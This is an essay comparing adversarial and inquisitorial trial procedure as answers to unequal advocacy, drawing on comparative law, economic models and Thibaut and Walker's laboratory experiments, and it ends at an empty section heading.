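# Inquisitorial and adversarial procedure as responses to unequal advocacy

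## How the two procedures work and where an advocate's skill enters

Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure are the two main traditions for establishing the facts of a court case. In adversarial procedure, used in England, the United States and most other common-law countries, the parties gather and present the evidence and question the witnesses, while the judge (sometimes with a jury) mainly listens and decides. In inquisitorial procedure, typical of continental Europe, a judge or other neutral official directs the gathering of evidence and does most of the questioning. Lawyers appear in both, but the procedures differ in who has process control, which is the power to choose and present the evidence, as distinct from the power to decide.

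Process control matters most when one side has a much better lawyer than the other. Unequal advocacy is a difference between the two sides in skill, money or time for finding evidence and arguing, regardless of who is right. A legal system can leave the parties in charge and try to equalize them, for instance by paying for the poorer side's lawyer, or it can give the work to a neutral investigator, an official who must look for evidence on both sides and has no stake in who wins. Writers on procedure often assume that a neutral investigator makes the lawyers matter less. Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025), an introductory commentary, describes the inquisitorial model as less dependent on lawyers' skill and resources but offers no evidence for this.

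### One car accident, two procedures

Murray's *A Comparative Law Experiment* describes how a 1997 seminar at Harvard Law School tried the same simulated injury claim twice, once under American rules and once under German ones. Raymond Cluney was a passenger in a friend's car when it hit a car driven by Alfrieda Borak at a junction in Maine. He broke a vertebra and sued her. Borak was certain she had stopped at the stop sign. There were two witnesses. Christina Godard, on her porch nearby, had seen a car roll into the junction without stopping. Harold Anderson, a police officer, had a statement from Cluney's driver, who admitted driving at fifty miles per hour where the limit was twenty-five. Dr. Theresa Swallow, who had treated the injury, was the expert. Each side had some evidence in its favor.

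Under American procedure the lawyers come to trial with a full file of sworn pretrial testimony, witness statements and medical reports. The judge has almost none of this, only the pleadings and short memoranda that list issues, witnesses and exhibits. Each side chooses its own witnesses and often prepares them, so the lawyer hears their testimony before the court does, as Damaska observes in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. Cluney's lawyer would call Godard and draw out her story. Borak's lawyer would then cross-examine her, and could stress that she had turned to go indoors before the crash. The judge may ask questions too, but he knows too little about the case to ask many good ones, and an appeal court may reverse him if he intervenes too much.

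English judges work under similar limits. *Does the Adversarial System Serve Us Well?* (Thomas, 2023) takes its description of the system from Lord Denning's 1957 judgment in *Jones v National Coal Board*. Denning held that a judge in a civil dispute may not call a witness he thinks might throw light on the facts. Under that rule, if neither side called Anderson, the court would decide without hearing him.

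Each side also finds its own medical expert. Kötz (2003) served as an expert for German courts and for parties before the High Court in London, and he compares the two arrangements in *Civil Justice Systems in Europe and the United States*. In London he found it hard to resist joining the client's team, hiding doubts and playing down the weak parts of the case.

In the German version, Cluney's lawyer had less to start with, only her client's account and public records such as the police report. The complaint stated the facts in detail and named the evidence for them. The lawyer listed Godard as a witness without having spoken to her, which fits German practice. Hauschka writes in *Central Issues of Business Litigation in West German Civil Courts* that a West German judge would consider it almost a crime for a lawyer to phone a witness and tell them what to say.

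The judges, who had read both sides' pleadings, then held a first hearing and questioned Cluney and Borak directly. Within a few minutes they had reduced the dispute to three issues: whether Borak was negligent, whether Cluney shared the blame for riding without a seat belt with a driver who had been drinking, and how badly the injury still affected him. They decided to hear Godard and Anderson, and they appointed Dr. Swallow as the court's expert, with four written questions to answer. (In a larger case the expert would have no link to either party. Bohlander, in *The German Advantage Revisited*, writing as a German judge, says that courts choose from lists supplied by chambers of commerce and other bodies.)

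When Godard testifies in such a court, the judge asks her to tell her story in her own words, then questions her to test it and fill in gaps. The lawyers question her next. Kötz reports that they usually ask little, because the judge has already covered the subject and a long examination by counsel would imply that the court had not done its job properly. The judge also dictates a summary of Godard's testimony for the record, though she and the lawyers may suggest corrections. Chambers' *Litigation 2025* (2025), a guide for practitioners, still describes a German judge who directs the taking of evidence and can question anyone at any time.

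### A criminal case in France

In a serious French criminal case, the official's work starts long before trial. An investigating judge, the *juge d'instruction*, questions the suspect and witnesses, orders searches and appoints experts. French law requires her to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, though judges have not always done so. The defence lawyer can ask for further steps, but the judge may refuse. The results go into a written case file, the dossier, which a different judge reads before presiding at the trial.

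Damaska explains that this procedure needs a file because the judge, who does the questioning, must learn the case beforehand. Nobody can question a witness usefully without some idea of the case and of the witness's part in it. The drawback is that the judge enters the courtroom with somebody's version of events already in mind. He questions the accused and the witnesses first, which leaves the parties with what Damaska calls "a few informational crumbs". After the evidence, both sides argue much as they would in an English or American court.

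### What the labels hide

In a German civil case, only the parties can allege facts and name witnesses, and the judge must accept a fact that one side asserts and the other does not dispute, even if he doubts it. Kötz calls the label "inquisitorial" "downright wrong" for continental civil courts, which are often mistakenly thought to investigate the facts themselves.

Bohlander shows how far this goes with a claim for 25,000 marks in repairs to a new Mercedes. The owner names witnesses to prove who was driving and whose car it was, but offers no proof of the repair costs. The other driver disputes everything and offers no evidence. The court hears no witnesses and dismisses the claim. A judge who looked for the missing proof on his own initiative might face a motion to remove him for bias. Criminal courts on the continent have wider powers and may investigate even when the defendant has confessed.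 The word "inquisitorial" therefore fits the French criminal case far better than the German civil one, where the judge controls the choice and questioning of witnesses but the parties still supply the facts and evidence.

No country runs a pure version of either procedure. Thomas notes that investigating judges handle only a small minority of French criminal investigations, and that prosecutors oversee most of the others. England has the coroner's inquest, in which an official investigates a death, chooses the witnesses and hears the evidence. An inquest formally has no parties, but Thomas says that lawyers for the families and institutions involved still fight hard, and that it matters a great deal who has a lawyer and how good the lawyer is. This suggests that giving a neutral official process control may not remove the effects of unequal advocacy.

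### Five points where skill can change a result

A better advocate can gain an advantage in finding evidence, selecting it, questioning witnesses, arguing, and bargaining over a settlement or a plea.

| | English or American court | German civil court | French criminal case with an investigating judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | Each side's lawyers | The parties | Police and investigating judge; the defence may request steps |
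| Selecting evidence | Each side's lawyers | The parties propose, the court chooses | Mainly the investigating judge, through the file |
| Questioning witnesses | Each side's lawyers | The judge, then the lawyers | The judge, then the lawyers |
| Arguing | Each side's lawyers | Each side's lawyers | Prosecutor and defence lawyer |
| Bargaining | The lawyers, sometimes with a judge's help | The lawyers, often from a judge's proposal | Prosecutor and defence lawyer, where the law allows a guilty plea |

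A neutral investigator with full powers takes over most of the work of finding and selecting evidence and questioning witnesses. The German civil judge questions the witnesses and makes the final decision about which evidence to hear, but the parties still have to find it. The Mercedes owner lost for lack of an expert on the repair costs, whom a competent lawyer would have named. In every system, lawyers still make the arguments.

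The advocates also still bargain over settlements, though on different terms. In the Harvard simulation, the American judge pressed for a settlement but could offer only generalities, since he had seen little of the evidence and a jury would decide the case. The talks stalled with Cluney asking for $20,000 and Borak offering $10,000. A German judge who suggests a settlement has read the pleadings and will write the judgment if the talks fail, so the advocates presumably have less room to bluff.

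Few cases reach trial. Langbein (2012) reports in *The Disappearance of Civil Trial in the United States* that the share of American civil cases ending in trial has fallen since the 1930s from about 20% to below 2% in federal courts and below 1% in state courts. Most civil cases settle, typically after the lawyers negotiate among themselves, as Galanter describes in *The emergence of the judge as a mediator in civil cases*. Plea bargains produced 90% or more of American criminal convictions, according to most estimates available to Gross (1987) in *The American Advantage*. Trial procedure affects cases that end in a settlement or plea bargain only through what the two sides expect would happen at trial.

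In an earlier and better-known article, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Galanter discussed why advantages tend to accumulate on one side. He distinguished "one-shotters", who go to court once or rarely, from "repeat players" such as insurers, landlords and prosecutors. Cluney is a one-shotter, while a company insuring Borak would be a repeat player. A repeat player can draft its contracts and keep its records with the next lawsuit in mind. It has specialist lawyers and knows the court's staff. It can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one. Galanter thought that passive courts added to the advantage because they leave each side to build its own case. But much of the advantage arises outside the courtroom, where neither a good lawyer for Cluney nor a judge who asks questions can do much about it.

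European human rights law addresses the imbalance through the principle of equality of arms, part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent, but even full compliance would not make the opposing lawyers equally good. Thomas treats the principle as the theoretical basis of English procedure and admits that practice often falls short of it, most obviously when a skilled lawyer faces someone without a lawyer.

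### Langbein's case for the German judge

In 1985 John Langbein, an American law professor, argued in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* that judges should gather the facts. A German court takes evidence over as many hearings as it needs, so a surprise witness merely leads to another hearing. Nobody coaches the witnesses, and the experts answer to the court. The lawyers suggest lines of inquiry, supplement the judge's questions and argue the law. Langbein wrote that in such a court "the forensic skills of counsel can wrest no material advantage" (reprinted on the law blog Derecho Mercantil España, 2012).

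Ronald Allen and three co-authors replied in 1988 that Langbein had too little data for his conclusions and was comparing an idealized German system with the actual American one. In Bohlander's summary, they objected that the court depends on what the parties put forward, that many of the parties' lawyers are not up to the task, and that an active judge is liable to prejudge the case. They cited a study of how German judges dictate testimony, which suggested that a judge can distort what a witness said or steer the witness toward the judge's own view. If they were right, both the lawyers' skill in the pleadings and the judge's bias afterwards affect a German case.

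Bohlander agreed with each camp on different points. He rejected Langbein's claim that lawyers guide the judge to promising lines of inquiry. He said the judge mostly guides the lawyers, and has a legal duty to point out gaps in their pleadings. He agreed with Allen that a large share of attorneys could not conduct a case without that help, and in his experience no lawyer had ever looked for evidence that the client did not already know about. This supports Langbein in an odd way, because a weak lawyer may do less harm in Germany, where the judge does part of the lawyer's work. But this is one judge's impression from the 1990s, and he did not compare outcomes.

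Gross accepted that German litigation was cheaper and quicker, but that may not hold for inquisitorial procedure in general. Spamann, in *Legal Origin, Civil Procedure, and the Quality of Contract Enforcement*, found no systematic difference between common-law and civil-law countries in the duration or cost of first-instance cases. Gross did not accept Langbein's further claim that German courts are more accurate, because outsiders rarely know the truth of a case and the few disputes that reach judgment are a poor sample of all disputes. He thought German courts were probably more consistent, but he considered consistency a separate and lesser virtue.

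He distinguishes two questions about judge-led procedure, whether its outcomes depend less on the advocates and whether they are more accurate. The first concerns persuadability, which is how much a judge's decision changes with who the advocate is when the merits of the case stay the same. A judge who always believed the police would have very low persuadability, since no defence lawyer could change his mind, but he would be wrong whenever the police were. Conversely, partisan lawyers may find evidence that no official would have looked for, making results more accurate on average but also more dependent on who could afford the better lawyer.

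The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that judge-led inquiry would be inaccurate, because an investigator's first diagnosis quickly becomes a conclusion. Gross thought it equally likely that a judge who can ask questions is better able to test a first diagnosis than one who can only listen. He knew of no evidence that could settle the matter.

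## Economic models of trials with unequal parties

Economists have tried to compare the two procedures using theoretical models. They specify what the parties and the judge know, what each of them wants, and what it costs to find or distort evidence. They then work out how the parties and the judge would behave if each acted in their own interest and anticipated the others. These models can show which assumptions make one procedure more accurate than the other, but not how real courts perform. The rankings depend heavily on whether the parties can lie and how much the judge knows about them.

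In most of these models, an inquisitorial judge bases her decision only on evidence she finds herself. No German civil court is this purely inquisitorial, because the parties still supply the evidence.

### What a judge can learn from silence

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin 1997, published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates a dispute himself with one who only listens to the parties. Each party may or may not know the truth. A party who knows it can disclose it or keep quiet but cannot lie, because the arbitrator can verify any disclosure. The investigating arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. He has one unbiased source, while the listening arbitrator has two biased ones. Shin found that the adversarial procedure was strictly better.

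The result depends on what the arbitrator can infer from a party's silence. A party with favorable evidence will produce it, so a silent party has either found nothing or found something harmful. The more likely a party is to know the truth, the more reason the arbitrator has to infer from its silence that it is withholding harmful evidence.

A simplified, invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the plaintiff and the defendant are equally likely to be in the right. The plaintiff, a large company with good records, learns the truth 90% of the time, and the defendant learns it 50% of the time. Whoever learns that they are right proves it. If both are silent, the odds are five to one that the defendant is right, because a plaintiff in the right would be silent only one time in ten, and a defendant in the right one time in two. The judge therefore rules for the defendant, and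 she is wrong only when the plaintiff was right and did not know it, which happens in 5% of all cases. An investigator who learned the truth 70% of the time, the average of the two parties, and otherwise tossed a coin would be wrong in 15% of cases.

Shin traces the advantage to increasing returns. Each improvement in a party's information is worth more to the judge than the last, because it also makes that party's silence more revealing. Nothing similar happens when an investigator becomes better informed. (If both parties in the example learned the truth 70% of the time, the two procedures would tie. Shin's fuller model gives the adversarial procedure a strict advantage.)

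In this example, inequality between the parties helps the judge, and the less informed party gets the benefit of the doubt. But the judge has to know which party is better informed. If she wrongly thought they were equal and tossed a coin whenever both were silent, she would be wrong in 15% of cases, no better than the investigator, and five out of six of those mistakes would hurt the defendant. The example also covers only unequal knowledge. A skilled advocate has no advantage, since nobody can make a fact look better than it is. Lawyers also cannot question the other side to suggest that it is hiding something, a tactic that Fluet and Lanzi model in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*.

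Parties may also stay silent because testifying is expensive. Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, suppose that both sides know the true damages and that each can prove them at a fixed cost. For example, if the judge expects damages of $50,000 and testimony costs $5,000, the plaintiff will testify only when the true figure is at least $55,000, and the defendant only when it is $45,000 or less. If neither testifies, the judge infers that the true figure lies in between and awards $50,000, which is off by less than $5,000.

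The inquisitorial judge in this model must decide whether to order testimony before she knows whether the case needs it. Inquisitorial procedure does better than adversarial procedure when accuracy matters very little, because the judge can refuse all testimony, and when it matters a great deal, because she can require testimony in every case. When accuracy matters moderately, adversarial procedure does better, because the parties testify when the judge's starting estimate is badly wrong and otherwise save the cost of testifying.

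### When the parties can distort the evidence

Shin suspected that his result depended on the assumption that nobody can lie. Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, allows lying. Two parties know exactly how strong a case is, and each reports the case's strength to a judge who must find for one of them. A party can exaggerate, but the more it exaggerates, the more it loses, for instance in experts' fees or reputation. When the case is very one-sided, the party in the wrong would have to exaggerate so much that winning would not be worth it, so both tell the truth. In closer cases, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates by an unpredictable amount. Because the judge cannot predict the amount, she cannot subtract it, and she sometimes decides wrongly.

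An earlier version of the article, *Competition in Signaling* (2021), applies this to courts. An investigator who is likely enough to obtain precise enough information will make almost no mistakes, so she will do better than a judge who relies on the two parties. Shin's ranking can therefore reverse. A good enough investigator will beat any imperfect procedure, but the reversal also follows from Shin's own rule that the investigator is as well informed as the parties. Vaccari's parties know everything, so under that rule she would too, and she would never be wrong.

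The judge in Vaccari's model considers how easily each party can exaggerate and how much it has at stake, so she demands more from one side than the other. If the parties are alike, she sides with the more extreme report. Vaccari also finds that when exaggerating becomes harder for one party, the other reveals more. The reverse should also hold, so an advocate who makes it easier for one side to exaggerate would make the opposing side less candid.

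When Emons and Fluet allow exaggeration, they reach a more reassuring result about accuracy because their judge sets damages instead of picking a winner. A party who testifies exaggerates by an amount the judge can work out, so she subtracts it and awards the correct sum. The only loss is the money spent on the distortion. If she orders both parties to testify, she gives each report half the weight, and each party exaggerates half as much as it would alone. Because the cost of exaggerating rises with the square of the amount, each party spends a quarter as much on distortion, and together they spend half as much as one party testifying alone. When distortion is a large expense and testifying is otherwise cheap, a judge who insists on hearing both sides does better than the adversarial procedure, regardless of how much accuracy matters.

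But Emons and Fluet give both parties the same costs, which the judge knows. A difference in skill that the judge does not know about would lead to a wrong award. Suppose she expects the plaintiff to overstate damages by $10,000 when only he testifies. If he has found an expert who charges half as much for the same distortion, he will overstate them by $20,000. The judge subtracts $10,000, and the plaintiff receives $10,000 too much.

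Advocates can also mislead a court when the facts are not in dispute. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a trial in which both sides have all the evidence and each offers the court an account of what it means. The court tries to choose the account more likely to have produced the evidence. If it could always tell which was more likely, both sides would offer the most likely account, because an opponent could beat any exaggeration with a more likely account.

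A court that makes mistakes gives them a reason to exaggerate. If L<sub>P</sub> and L<sub>D</sub> are the likelihoods of the evidence under the plaintiff's and the defendant's accounts, the plaintiff wins with probability

L<sub>P</sub><sup>λ</sup> / (L<sub>P</sub><sup>λ</sup> + L<sub>D</sub><sup>λ</sup>),

where λ measures how well the court can tell the accounts apart. If the plaintiff's account is twice as likely, he wins half the time when λ is 0, two-thirds of the time when it is 1 and four-fifths when it is 2. A more extreme account wins less often but pays more when it does win. Froeb and colleagues show that when this trade-off differs between the parties, the average award is biased toward the one with the more extreme and less likely account. The bias disappears as the court becomes more discerning or the evidence accumulates. Their inquisitorial benchmark is a court that interprets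 the evidence perfectly by itself, which is a generous assumption.

### Who searches, and who pays

Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) explains why it can be difficult to motivate one neutral investigator to search for evidence on both sides. Suppose that nobody can observe the investigator's effort, so her reward can depend only on the decision that follows. Evidence for one side alone leads to a ruling for that side, while evidence for both sides, or for neither, leads to a compromise. An investigator who has worked hard on both sides can therefore end up with the same result as one who has done nothing. If she is rewarded for clear rulings, she has a reason to stop once she has found evidence for the plaintiff, because evidence for the defendant would cancel it out. If she is rewarded for compromises, she can earn the reward without searching. Two advocates, each rewarded when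 their own side wins, do not face this conflict.

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim 2014) also finds that advocates work harder. *The Inquisitor Judge's Trilemma* (Nakao and Tsumagari 2012) shows that a judge with three tasks may do one of them better only by doing another worse. On expert witnesses, *Centralized versus Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim 2017) finds that a party may pay for an expert when the judge would think it too expensive, but that the judge decides more accurately with her own expert than with the same amount of advice from a party's expert.

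Iossa and Palumbo, in *Information provision and monitoring of the decision maker*, consider a judge who may abuse her discretion and a losing party who may appeal. In their model, appeals restrain the judge more effectively when the parties, rather than an independent investigator, supply the information.

Partisans can also spend too much. Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, treats a lawsuit as a contest in which each party's share of the disputed sum equals its share of the total effort. Two equal parties each spend a quarter of the sum, so together they spend $50,000 on a dispute over $100,000. The more weight the court gives to the judge's own findings, the less the parties spend. If those findings determine half the award, total spending falls to $25,000.

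Parisi solves the model for parties with equal costs, but the same equations also work for unequal costs. Suppose the merits of the plaintiff's case are worth $50,000 of the $100,000, and the defendant's lawyers can produce the same effort at half the price. The two sides spend equal amounts, about $22,000 each, but the defendant gets twice as much effort. The plaintiff receives a third, about $33,000. If the judge's own findings, assumed to be correct, determine half the award, she receives about $42,000. Judicial investigation therefore halves the effect of unequal advocacy, but this result follows largely from the model's assumptions. The rest of the award depends only on the parties' efforts, and a stronger case does not make a party's evidence easier to find.

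Parisi concludes that the best system is probably a mixture of inquisitorial and adversarial procedure, with more weight on the judge's findings where courts investigate efficiently and private litigation is expensive. This conclusion assumes that the judge chooses her own effort for the good of society. If she is lazy or self-interested, society may have no way to get the right effort from everyone.

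Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, focus on the parties' wealth when comparing the two procedures. They find that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But the parties' wealth limits how much they can investigate, and a poor defendant may not be able to pay for the search that would clear him. The inquisitorial procedure can be better overall because the state controls all the spending on investigation. This result supports state funding for a poor defendant's lawyer and investigator as much as it supports using a neutral investigator.

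### The most favorable evidence or the average

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat the comparison as a statistical problem. Evidence about a disputed quantity, such as the amount of damages, comes from observations that vary around the truth and cost money to collect. In the adversarial procedure, each party reports only its most favorable item, and the court bases its estimate on the difference between the two. The inquisitorial court takes the average of a sample. The parties are better informed than the inquisitorial investigator, who has the advantage of being neutral. Kobayashi and Froeb find that neither procedure is always better.

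It may seem odd that two slanted reports could lead a court to the truth. Froeb and Kobayashi had shown how this can happen in a 1996 article, which Botelho (2001) summarizes in *Strategic behavior at trial*. The parties flip a coin whose bias is in dispute. The plaintiff reports only heads and the defendant only tails, and a naive jury takes what it sees for a random sample. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time and each party flips it 100 times, the plaintiff will report about 70 heads and the defendant about 30 tails, so the jury reaches the right answer. Favorable evidence is easier to find for the party who is right. Now let the defendant afford 300 flips. He will report about 90 tails, and the jury will conclude that the coin lands heads only 44% of the time. (The flip counts are illustrative.)

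Froeb and Kobayashi found that competition between the parties could also overcome a jury's initial bias. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino (2000) modeled the bias differently and found that the parties' evidence could make it worse.

A second hypothetical example compares the midpoint of the extremes with the average. Suppose each piece of evidence is equally likely to fall anywhere within 1 unit of the truth. The plaintiff collects some pieces and reports the highest, the defendant reports the lowest of his own, and the court takes the midpoint. The investigator collects as many pieces as both parties together and averages them. The measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth and equals the square of the bias plus the variance.

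The highest of *n* pieces lies on average (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) above the truth, with a variance of 4*n*/((*n* + 1)²(*n* + 2)). With nine pieces each, the plaintiff's report is on average 0.8 too high and the defendant's 0.8 too low, so these average errors cancel at the midpoint of the two reports. The midpoint has a mean squared error of about 0.016, slightly lower than the 0.019 of an investigator who averages 18 pieces.

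If the defendant can afford only three pieces of evidence, his report is on average just 0.5 too low. The midpoint is then 0.15 too high on average, and its error rises to about 0.068, compared with 0.028 for an investigator who averages 12 pieces. If a unit is $10,000, the richer plaintiff receives $1,500 too much on average. This shift directly measures persuadability, since it would disappear if the defendant could search as thoroughly as the plaintiff.

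| Pieces of evidence (plaintiff and defendant) | Error of the parties' procedure | Error of an unbiased investigator | Investigator's bias at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 0.016 | 0.019 | None; the parties are already ahead |
| 6 and 6 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.05 |
| 9 and 3 | 0.068 | 0.028 | 0.20 |
| 9 and 3, court subtracts 0.15 | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.13 |
| 9 and 3, court also reweights the reports | 0.027 | 0.028 | None; the parties are slightly ahead |

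An investigator may be biased too. If her estimate is always off by some amount *b*, her mean squared error rises by *b*². When one party has nine pieces of evidence and the other has three, her error stays below that of the parties' procedure until *b* exceeds about 0.20. This threshold is higher than the 0.15 bias of the parties' procedure because her average varies less from case to case. If the same 12 pieces are divided equally between the parties, the threshold falls to 0.05, so equalizing the parties removes most of the case for an investigator in this example.

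The investigator can also be somewhat lazy when the parties are unequal, which matters given Dewatripont and Tirole's argument. An unbiased investigator needs only five pieces of evidence to do slightly better than parties with nine and three, but she needs 21 when the parties have nine each.

A court that knows about the imbalance can correct for it. If it subtracts 0.15 from the midpoint, the bias disappears and the error falls from 0.068 to 0.046. This is still worse than the investigator's error of 0.028, because the defendant's report is based on only three pieces of evidence and varies a lot. If the court instead corrects each report separately, taking 0.8 off the plaintiff's and adding 0.5 to the defendant's, and then gives the plaintiff's about 82% of the weight, the error falls to 0.027, marginally below the investigator's. Once the court has removed the slant, the richer party's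 report is the better guide because it is based on more evidence, though relying on it more may seem unfair.

To do this, the court must know how thoroughly each party searched, and a wrong guess can increase the error. If both parties had collected nine pieces of evidence and the court subtracted 0.15 anyway, the error would rise from 0.016 to 0.039. The parties may also change their behavior. Botelho models a court that chooses how to weigh the evidence and parties who anticipate its choice. He points out that a party might gain by revealing unfavorable information if the court discounts extreme claims.

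The example also favors the adversarial procedure because no piece of evidence can be more than 1 unit from the truth, which makes the extremes unusually informative. If the evidence followed a bell curve, which has no such limit, the investigator's error would be less than a third of the parties' even with nine pieces each. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, study a related problem, in which an evaluator judges a claim from the most favorable of several observations. They find that the evaluator can gain when that observation is selected from a larger pool, but can lose when extreme observations are common enough.

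## Laboratory comparisons of party-run and judge-run fact-finding

In laboratory experiments, researchers can run different procedures on the same case, using facts they wrote themselves, and can test whether people behave as the economic models assume. The best-known experiments on adversarial and inquisitorial procedure are a series that the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began at the University of North Carolina in the early 1970s. Among other things, they tested the common claim that opposing advocates uncover more facts than neutral officials would.

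### Partisan and court-serving lawyers

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a criminal case. In the case, two friends, Adams and Zemp, had been gambling heavily together and met in a tavern to talk. Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had used more force than self-defence allows.

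The students sat in separate cubicles and had five opportunities to buy facts about the case. Each new fact took more points than the last, just as an investigation gets harder once the easy evidence has been found, and the students believed that unspent points would increase their pay. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. The experimenters controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found were favorable to that student's side.

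Half of the students were partisans, who were told to advance one party's interests and whose pay depended partly on winning. The other half served the court. They were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and the verdict did not affect their pay. Every student knew which role the opposing lawyer supposedly had. The researchers then combined the results into pairs. Two partisans represented adversarial procedure, and two court-serving lawyers represented inquisitorial procedure. Lind and colleagues compared a mixed pair, with one of each, to a German criminal court, where the defence lawyer is partisan and the prosecutor is less partisan than in America.

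Partisans bought about as many facts overall as the court-serving students, an average of 21.7 each compared with 22.0. They bought significantly more only when the facts were unfavorable to their side, about 26 compared with 20. Partisans could stop early if they had a good case but had to keep looking for something to use if they had a bad one.

The students who served the court had no stake in the verdict and thought they were paying for each fact out of their own earnings, yet they searched as much as the partisans did. This is some evidence against Dewatripont and Tirole's pessimism about motivating a neutral investigator, though law students in a game may be more conscientious than an official with a full caseload.

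Partisans reported almost nothing that hurt their client, while students serving the court reported nearly the same mix of facts as they had found. The judge received between 18 and 20 different facts on average from each kind of pair, but the share favoring each party varied. The table lists the percentage of facts favorable to party A, followed by the percentage favorable to party B.

| Facts the lawyers found | Passed on by two court-serving lawyers | Passed on by a partisan for A and a court-serving lawyer | Passed on by two partisans |
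|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 75–25 | 75–25 | 88–12 | 64–36 |

(For two lawyers with the same role, the last row is the mirror image of the one above it.)

The partisans' different search efforts explain most of the shift from 25–75 to 36–64. When two partisans faced each other, the one with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, and about 7 of them (a quarter) were useful. The one with the strong case bought 17, and about 13 were useful. If each passed on only the useful facts, the judge would see a balance of 35–65.

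Lind and colleagues saw this help for the weaker side as a safeguard against unlucky investigations. If the first facts found give a misleading picture, partisan lawyers partly correct it, while lawyers serving the court pass the error on. But if the first facts give a true picture, partisan lawyers make a strong case look weaker than it is. Froeb and colleagues found a similar tilt toward the less likely account in their model.

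### One advocate against none

The mixed pair comes closest to unequal advocacy, because only one party has a lawyer who is trying to win. That party gained 8 to 13 percentage points regardless of the underlying facts.

The table also shows which parties are hurt by lacking a partisan lawyer when the other side has one. When only 25% of the facts favored a party, 36% of the facts the judge received were favorable if the party had a partisan lawyer, but only 12% if it had a court-serving one. When 75% of the facts favored the party, the figures were 64% and 67%. Having a lawyer who reported both sides therefore greatly hurt parties with weak evidence but did not hurt those with strong evidence. Each of these four figures comes from only eight pairs of students.

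When one lawyer served the court and the other was a partisan, the facts they reported favored the partisan's side overall, because the court's lawyer reported both sides and the partisan reported only one. An inquisitorial court might lean the same way when only one party has a good lawyer, unless the judge allows for the imbalance.

But a court-serving lawyer differs from a weak advocate, because he hands over facts that help the other side, whereas a weak advocate tries to win and finds too little. None of the pairs consisted of two partisans of different skill. All the students were in their first year of law school and paid the same prices for facts. A rough calculation suggests that a difference in resources could matter more than anything in the table. Suppose the facts are evenly balanced, one partisan can buy 24 of them and the other 12, and each passes on only the half that favors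 his side. The judge then receives twelve facts for one side and six for the other, a balance of 67–33. Two court-serving lawyers with those budgets would present a balance of 50–50.

The experiment also stopped before the verdict. Lind and colleagues measured which facts reached the judge, but a judge who knew that one lawyer was a partisan might have discounted that lawyer's facts.

In a 1977 review of *Procedural Justice*, Thibaut and Walker's 1975 collection of their experiments, Diamond and Zeisel doubted that real lawyers would work as hard as the students had for the party with the weak case. They noted that each student had a single case to win or lose, while an overworked public defender has many. He might give up on the bad ones, seek a plea bargain and spend his time on cases he could win. If so, the party with the weak case would lose the extra search that produced the shift to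 36–64.

Diamond and Zeisel also reinterpreted one of the smaller findings, that partisans passed on slightly more unfavourable facts when their opponent was a partisan too. Lind and colleagues suspected that competition led these students to mistake bad facts for good ones. Diamond and Zeisel thought the students might have been disclosing bad facts before the opponent could, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own client about a criminal record.

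### One presenter or two

In 1972 Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested Fuller's claim that adversarial presentation protects a judge from deciding too soon. College students judged a tavern fight from fifty short factual statements, half suggesting that the defendant had acted lawfully and half that he had not. Some students first heard about other cases in which the same kind of act was usually unlawful, which led them to expect guilt. Then either one presenter read out all fifty statements, or a prosecutor and a defence lawyer read out twenty-five each.

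Students who had no prior expectation reached similar verdicts whether they heard opposing advocates or a single presenter. Those who expected guilt convicted more often when they heard a single presenter. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the statements against the defendant. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what an advocate says because they expect it to be slanted, but listen less critically to someone who seems balanced. Whichever side came last had more influence.

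Damaska accepted these results but denied that the experiment compared the two procedures. An inquisitorial judge questions the witnesses, but in this experiment the judges sat silently in both conditions. Instead of evidence, they heard statements that they were apparently supposed to take as true, and they only had to decide what followed from them. Damaska thought this was more like listening to closing arguments, which opposing lawyers also deliver in continental courts.

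Damaska also pointed out that the experiment had no correct verdict, so the students who followed their bias might have been right. The evidence was exactly balanced, so even a weak expectation could tip the decision. He thought the experiment supported only the narrower conclusion that, in close cases, two opposing summaries of the facts protect better against a presumption of guilt than one does. That is still a reason for concern about the single official account in a French case file.

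Diamond and Zeisel objected more broadly that the program's inquisitorial conditions sometimes reached extremes that were "only parodies of the real world", such as a judge who learns about the case only by questioning the parties and alone decides when he has heard enough. Real European courts give lawyers a larger role. Showing that adversarial procedure outperforms an exaggerated version of inquisitorial procedure does not help much in choosing between real courts, and a mixture of the two procedures might be better than either.

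Damaska proposed a fairer test, in which researchers would film a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunk driver, and list every fact a viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film. Some judges would then question the witnesses themselves after preparing from a short file, while others would listen as opposing lawyers examined and cross-examined them. The researchers would check each judge's findings against the list. To study bias, they could first lead some judges to expect guilt.

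### What a lawyer's interview does to a witness

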